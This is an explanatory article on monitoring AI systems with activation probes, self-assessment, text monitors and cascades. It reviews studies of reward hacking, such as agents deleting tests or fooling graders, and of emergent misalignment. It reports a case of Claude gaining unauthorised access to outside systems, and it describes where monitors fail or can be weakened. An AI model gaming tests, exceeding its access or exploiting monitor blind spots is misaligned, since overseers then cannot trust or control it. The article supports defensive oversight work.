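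Probes found attempted hacks much better when their training labels counted failed attempts as hacks. An agent that deletes one failing test may still fail another, and a label based on success would count that attempt as harmless. Only 333 of the 2,478 shortcuts in the editable-test data succeeded. Probes trained to detect successes had AUROCs of 0.303 and 0.650 at finding all attempts, compared with 0.962 and 0.981 for the same designs trained on attempts. A developer who wants to know what a model is trying to do should therefore include failed attempts among the positive examples.

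Probes transferred unevenly to new kinds of cheating. When Jiang and colleagues left one kind out of the training data, the AUROC on that kind was about 0.99 for shortcuts in the program itself but only 0.76 to 0.82 for tampering with tests. On a separate set of programming tasks, the main probe's AUROC fell to 0.634, while a non-linear attention probe reached 0.917. The main probe may have learned to recognize what particular shortcuts look like in code more than any general intention to cheat.

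### A signal for gaming the metric

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examines reward hacking in three much larger open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. It reports hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples include copying a solution from memory, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that an evaluation is under way. Recognising an evaluation isn't cheating in itself, so the rates depend heavily on how Goodfire defined hacking.

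Goodfire built probes for reward hacking by computing a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. It reports that the probes caught hacks that text monitors reading the models' reasoning missed, and that they generalized well beyond their training data. The summary of these findings gives no figures for either claim. A count of hacks that only the probes caught would be hard to interpret without their false-alarm rate.

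Goodfire lists internet texts that strongly activate the signal to show that it represents a real concept. One describes computers built to be fast only during speed tests, and another describes a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. They have little in common with code, so the signal doesn't just reflect a coding style. But a model reading about gaming a metric isn't gaming one itself, so the same signal could also activate when an honest agent reports a flaw in its tests or reviews another agent's cheating. Good test cases would include honest discussions of cheating, and cheating that the model never describes in words.

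Goodfire sells interpretability tools, including activation-based monitoring, so it benefits if customers believe that models "know" when they are cheating and that probes can detect the cheating.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran a causal test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. They trained it with a grader that it could fool, for example by returning an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. At step 40 of training, the model treated this trick as a valid solution in its reasoning. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The submitted trick was the same, so a label based on the code alone would not distinguish the two cases.

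Beigi and colleagues asked the model about fixed solutions and used its answers to compute three directions: one for whether a solution is correct, one for what the grader will accept, and one for how to exploit the difference between the two. Removing these directions reduced hacking and left ordinary coding ability largely intact, so the model seems to use this information when it hacks. But removing knowledge of how to fool a grader would also reduce hacking, so the result doesn't show that the directions represent an intention to cheat.

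### Models fine-tuned to misbehave

Researchers can also obtain examples by training one model to misbehave and comparing it with a normal one. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. They trained linear classifiers on features extracted from the activations to tell which version had produced a reply.

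These labels mark every reply from the hacking version as positive, even the harmless ones, so the classifier can succeed by detecting any trace of the fine-tuning. Wilhelm and colleagues also compared its predictions with GPT-4o's judgments of the replies. For the fully trained hacking versions, the F1 scores were between 0.784 and 0.961. But if 90% of a model's replies are hacks, a monitor that flags every reply has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. The scores therefore don't show that the classifier can tell a model's hacks from its honest replies.

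Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, labelled individual answers instead. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six narrow datasets, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Each model answered 350 questions about subjects such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and GPT-4o mini rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5.

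Linear probes separated answers rated 3 or higher from the rest with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.95, and did best in the middle layers. A probe trained on one model also did better than chance on each of the other five. But all six models answered the same 350 questions. If a question about gender roles drew harmful answers from most of them, a probe trained on one model could score well on another by recognising the question. Testing on new questions as well as new models would rule this out. GPT-4o mini judged the answers from their text alone, so the results give no evidence that activations reveal harm that isn't visible in the text.

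These probes do not necessarily detect a harmful intention, either. Weckauff and colleagues asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. The models trained on financial, medical and extreme sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned system, although they also gave many harmful answers.

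The direction for harmful answers was almost at right angles to the direction for a model's rating of itself, and probes for one didn't reliably predict the other. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the models represent the two separately. But one set of activations comes from answers to questions about the world and the other from answers about the model itself, so the difference in task could also explain why the directions differ. A probe for harmful answers could still be useful on a model that describes itself as aligned, as long as nobody treats the probe's score as a measure of what the model intends.

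## Choosing a monitor for each kind of harm

A probe is worth using only if it does something that a simpler or cheaper monitor can't, or does the same thing early enough to matter. Developers can also filter for certain words, ask the model itself about the conversation, or have a second language model or a person read it. The table compares these options.

| Monitor | Extra cost | Earliest it can act | Access required | What it can take into account |
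|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Almost none | During the reply | The text | Listed words and phrases |
| Linear probe | Almost none | During the reply | The model's activations | Whatever the model has worked out and represents linearly |
| Probe with memory | Small | During the reply | Activations and many labelled sessions | The same, plus details kept from earlier in the session |
| Self-assessment | Small | Just after the reply | The running model | The conversation and what the model knows |
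| Text monitor | Moderate to high | After a delay | The text | The conversation, its own knowledge, and any records or search tools it has |
| Human review | Minutes of work | Hours or days later | The text and permission to read it | All of this, plus the account's history and answers to follow-up questions |

A text monitor about as capable as the model it checks can double the cost of running that model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Human review costs far more, since one person spending five minutes on each conversation would need about 42 years of full-time work to review a million of them.

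A company that uses a closed model over the internet can't probe it, because the company doesn't receive the model's activations. It could run an open model on the same text and probe that one instead, but the probe would then depend on the information in the open model's activations.

### Asking the model to assess itself

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

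This adds little compute because Claude has just processed the conversation. As a model reads, it stores the intermediate results that attention needs in a KV cache, so it can continue from there. A separate text monitor has to process the whole conversation and the policy from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the added compute at under 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate monitors.

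On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harm that both miss. Claude also learned to write its assessments from examples written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may miss the same kinds of harm as that model.

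A probe learns the harms in its training data, whereas self-assessment can draw on everything the model knows about harm. Anthropic tested this by leaving cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training examples. Detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Detection also improved greatly with model size, from about 16% of violations for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The 96% is higher than the 78% for Fable 5, presumably because the two figures come from different test data. These results fit the argument in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so stronger general models should find subtler cases.

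Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks. When Anthropic used it to stop replies in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Someone whose request is blocked learns that the wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore keeps the assessments hidden, groups them by customer every night, and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team.

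Grouping by account also makes a 1% false-alarm rate manageable. Suppose a harmless account has 100 conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. It would have about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more flags in a day. An account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags at a detection rate of 78%. But a security company's false flags wouldn't be independent, because its staff ask similar questions every day. An administrator can add a note to the instruction saying which software such a customer has permission to test. Dual-use requests often lack this kind of context.

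Self-assessment has found misuse that Anthropic's other monitors missed. 凤凰网 reports that one customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that in September 2026 self-assessment led Anthropic to a group automating romance and investment scams. Self-assessment is less suited to detecting deception by the model, because a model that misleads its user could also give a misleading assessment. A probe doesn't rely on the model's own report, although the deception probes described earlier have other serious problems.

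### Asking first, then probing

A developer can also ask the model a question and probe its activations instead of reading its answer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, call this prompted probing. They gave a version of GPT-4o a passage followed by a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt.

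The question can lead the model to combine information that it might otherwise leave separate. For example, asking whether Ann may see Ben's record could prompt the model to make a comparison that a linear probe can't. Such a question also helped the privacy probe that did well on unseen situations, since its prompts asked whether each disclosure was acceptable.

Tillman and Mossing tested the method on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline, but probes did substantially better with enough training data. Prompted probes beat ordinary ones, especially with few training examples or when the training and test passages differed in language or format. When prompting would take too much computation, probes on sparse autoencoder features did better than probes on the raw activations.

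The amount of processing depends on whether the question comes before or after the conversation. Suppose a conversation has 2,000 tokens, each question has 30, and the developer checks for ten kinds of harm. If the questions come first, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for about 20,000 tokens. If they come afterwards, it processes the conversation once and then each question, for 2,300 tokens, because the conversation's activations are the same whichever question follows. Tillman and Mossing had to process each conversation a second time because they first rewrote it as plain text. Adding the questions directly to the live conversation, as Anthropic does for self-assessment, would reduce the extra processing to 300 tokens.

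These experiments don't cover harms that depend on who is asking, where a question might help most. The harassment test also had only 373 harmless passages, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about four false alarms, too few to determine which method is best at a strict threshold.

### A cascade in numbers

Companies often combine a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a single text monitor reading both sides of each conversation cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but its compute use led the company to adopt a cascade, where a light first stage screens everything and a stronger model checks only what the first stage flags.

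Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the harmless ones:

0.90 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 999,000 = 900 + 49,950 = 50,850

A text monitor reads only these 50,850 conversations. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 855 correct alerts and about 500 false alerts. The last column assumes a person spends five minutes on each alert.

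| Arrangement | Conversations the text monitor reads | Harmful conversations found | False alerts | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 900 | 49,950 | 4,238 |
| Text monitor alone | 1,000,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 912 |
| Probe, then text monitor | 50,850 | 855 | 500 | 113 |

The cascade finds 95 fewer harmful conversations than the text monitor alone, but it runs the text monitor on only about 5% of the traffic and eliminates most of the human work. If running the text monitor on all traffic would double the service's compute, the cascade would add about 5%. Self-assessment of every conversation could take even less compute, so a cascade isn't always the most compute-efficient way to use a language model's judgment.

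The estimate of 500 false alerts depends on the two monitors making unrelated mistakes. But both might tend to flag the same harmless conversations, such as those in which chemistry teachers ask about toxic gases. The text monitor would flag 9,990 harmless conversations if it read everything. If the probe also flags all of these, the cascade raises 9,990 false alerts, about 20 times as many as expected. A developer should therefore measure the text monitor's false-alarm rate on conversations that the probe has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

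Shared misses increase the number of harmful conversations the cascade finds. On its own, the text monitor misses 50. If the probe misses the same 50 and another 50, the text monitor makes no further mistakes, and the cascade finds 900 instead of 855. But the second stage then provides no backup on the cases that are hardest for the probe, so even a much better text monitor couldn't raise the total above 900.

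For the monitors to back each other up, the developer has to run both on every conversation and respond if either one flags it. If their misses are unrelated, the pair would miss only 5 of the 1,000 harmful conversations (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05). If the probe also missed every harmful conversation that the text monitor missed, the pair would miss 50. Running both also raises about 59,000 false alerts if the false alarms are unrelated, and it takes as much compute as running the text monitor alone.

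### Harm that never reaches the second stage

A probe can have a high overall detection rate and still miss most of one kind of harm. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are privacy violations that depend on who is asking, and the probe scores them like harmless ones, flagging only 5 by chance. If it catches 895 of the other 900, its overall detection rate is still 90%. The text monitor might recognise 95 of the 100 privacy violations if it received them all, but it receives only the 5 that the probe flagged.

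If the probe can't distinguish privacy violations from harmless conversations, it is better to give this kind of harm its own route to the second stage than to lower the probe's threshold. A threshold low enough to pass on half of the violations would also pass on half of all harmless conversations. For example, a simple rule could send every conversation in which an agent opens a medical record to a text monitor that is also given the user's role.

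Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a real example of a loss at the first stage. Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to search for transcripts where this could have happened, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. While collecting material for an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered more transcripts with internet access that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

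Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A simple filter was a sensible first stage because an agent that connects to an outside system usually leaves an address in the transcript. Such a filter is less well suited to detecting requests for someone else's medical history, which contain no comparable marker.

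Random checks help find harm that a first stage misses, but they are inefficient when harm is rare. In the worked example, the probe leaves 949,150 conversations unflagged, and 100 of them are harmful. A random 1% sample of these contains about one harmful conversation on average, and none about 37% of the time. The text monitor would raise about 95 false alerts on the same sample. A developer can learn more by planting known examples of each kind of harm in the traffic and counting how many reach a human reviewer.

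### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade, which monitors the company's own internal use of its models. It is meant to detect misbehaviour by the models, such as unauthorised actions by an agent, early enough for people to intervene. It has four automated layers before the human response:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews activity.
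- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.

*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* describes the probes as checking every token a model generates and escalating worrying signals. A text monitor would be expensive to run this often. But the system could miss a whole kind of misbehaviour if the probes don't detect it, and the deception probes described earlier often failed on new kinds of lies.

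OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it. Recorded incidents can show whether the monitors catch a known problem again, while audits may find problems that nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI also considers how to monitor agents without encouraging them to hide what they are doing. Training a model to lower a probe's score, or searching for prompts that lower it, can weaken the probe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as a defence alongside sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and safeguards that block actions.

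Probes can also help at the end of a cascade, by predicting when the text monitor is wrong. A developer runs the text monitor on labelled conversations, marks each judgment as right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict those marks. In the worked example, the text monitor clears about 49,500 conversations, 45 of which are harmful. A reviewer who checked these at random would find one harmful conversation in every 1,100. If a probe selected 1% of the cleared conversations, including 20 of the 45 harmful ones, the reviewer would find one in every 25. But the developer needs many examples of the monitor's mistakes to train the probe, and the monitor may make different mistakes after each update.

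### From a score to an alarm

To act on a probe's scores, an operator needs an alarm policy, which defines how to combine the scores over a message, session or task, which threshold to use, and what happens when the combined score exceeds it.

A high AUROC isn't enough to make any of these choices. On the high-stakes requests mentioned earlier, Gao also combined the activation probe with features of the text. This raised the AUROC only from 0.945 to 0.957, but detection rose from 50% to 64% with the threshold set for 5% false alarms. Combining the two therefore helped much more than one would expect from the AUROCs, although the combined monitor still missed over a third of the high-stakes requests.

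False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent takes n steps and each has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If steps are independent, a false alarm rate of 5% per step gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Keeping the chance at 5% over twenty steps would require a rate of about 0.26% per step. But steps are rarely independent. If a harmless task triggers the alarm either at every step or not at all, the rate for the whole task stays at 5%. The operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole tasks.

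The number of harmless examples also limits how strict a threshold can be. By Gao's formula, mentioned earlier, the minimum for a false-alarm rate of at most α with 95% confidence is

log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

Justifying a false-alarm rate of 10% takes 29 harmless examples, and justifying a rate of 0.1%, the level at which Anthropic tested its weapons probe, takes 2,995. The examples have to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. In one of Gao's tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent harmless tasks were available for setting the threshold. Even a threshold that raised no alarms on those tasks couldn't have been justified at a 10% rate, so Gao's procedure didn't set one.

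A threshold set with enough examples can still give the wrong false-alarm rate after a distribution shift. In Gao's test of an agent exposed to planted instructions, thresholds meant to keep the rate at or below 10% gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. The rate can also be acceptable on average but high for one group, such as security researchers or people writing in a second language.

### How many harmful examples a probe needs

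Developers usually have plenty of harmless conversations but may have only a few confirmed examples of a new or rare harm. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for two tasks, detecting spam email and detecting dishonest answers that a model gives under pressure. They used between 1 and 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negative examples or a large number of them.

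Using all the negative examples instead of a balanced set improved the probes. With 1,750 legitimate emails, the AUROC of the five best probes rose by an average of 0.045, and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9 percentage points. With 340 honest answers, the gains were 0.055 and 3 points. Once there were 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives made almost no difference to AUROC.

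But the advantage didn't fully carry over to text messages. On these, training the email probes with many negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 3 points. The extra emails may have taught the probes more about legitimate email than about spam. A developer should therefore collect harmless examples from several sources instead of adding more from one.

A language model can also write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way raised detection by about 10 points, roughly as much as doubling it with real ones. Using 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the model that wrote the examples.

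These tests are easier than most kinds of harm detection. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model already classified correctly when asked. A few examples may be enough to find a distinction that a model already represents clearly. The probe that did well at detecting harmful requests with persuasive justifications used far more data, with 2,000 examples per class. A developer with ten examples can build a probe to look for more cases, but ten examples are too few to measure how many cases it misses.

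### When the model changes

Developers update their models often, and each update changes the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests whether an old probe still works. It trains probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, then applies them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

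The direction from safe to unsafe requests rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of data used for training and −0.015 to +0.053 on other data. Even if the gap between safe and unsafe requests turns 35° away from the old direction, cos 35° ≈ 0.82 of it still lies along that direction. The probes on the distilled models kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, more than this calculation predicts.

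An update can make a probe's old threshold unsafe even if AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of −0.67 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 2, the ranking of requests doesn't change and neither does AUROC, but the same threshold now flags 37% of the harmless requests. The developer can correct this by setting a new threshold, without retraining the probe.

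Some updates do more damage. As described earlier, one version of Gemma 3 needed a new direction after instruction training, and fine-tuning a model to be more helpful reversed its privacy direction. The probes that transferred well read plain prompts without the tokens that mark conversation turns, so they may behave differently in a chat service. After each update, a developer should rerun the old test set. If the ranking holds, the developer can reset the threshold using only new harmless conversations. Otherwise, the probe needs retraining on the updated model's activations.

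### A procedure for choosing

Suppose a company runs a health assistant and wants to catch replies that recommend a dangerous dose. It could choose a monitor in five steps.

1. **Name what the judgment needs.** The company lists the facts that a careful pharmacist would use, such as the drug's daily limit, the patient's age and other medicines the patient takes. It then checks which of these are in the conversation or the company's records and which the model is likely to know. If a necessary fact is in none of these places, the assistant has to ask for it, and a better monitor won't help.

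2. **Build matched harmless examples.** For each dangerous reply, the company writes a safe one about the same drug in the same style, changing only the dose or the interval. Pharmacists check the labels. The company varies the changes so that a phrase like "every hour" doesn't always indicate danger, and it also includes ordinary questions about exercise or sleep, because the monitor will mostly read harmless conversations.

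3. **Train a text baseline on the same examples.** Word counts are a good start, followed by a small language model. If a baseline does as well as the probe on new pairs, the company can use the baseline and avoid depending on activations. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* makes the related point that finding something interpretable inside a model doesn't show that it improves safety over simpler methods.

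4. **Test under shift at the working false-alarm rate.** The company sets a threshold on one group of harmless conversations and tests it on others, with drugs that were not in the training data, typing errors and longer discussions. It reports detection separately for overdoses, dangerous combinations and doses for children, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them. If several monitors will work together, it also tests the whole cascade.

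5. **Choose the cheapest arrangement that passes.** If the probe separates new matched pairs, it can run on every reply. If it detects only that a conversation is about medicine and that much is at stake, it can still serve as a first stage, with a text monitor that looks up the dose as the second. If it misses a particular kind of dangerous reply, the company sends those conversations to the text monitor by another route, such as a rule that applies whenever a reply contains a drug name and a number.

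The same steps can lead to different choices for different harms. For explicit threats, the text baseline may be enough. For requests to scan a network, the first step will probably show that the monitor needs a record of who owns the network, and a probe may then be useful mainly for finding the conversations that need an ownership check. When Maria's insurer asks about her health, the login system can supply the insurer's role, so a probe only has to detect which information the insurer is requesting.
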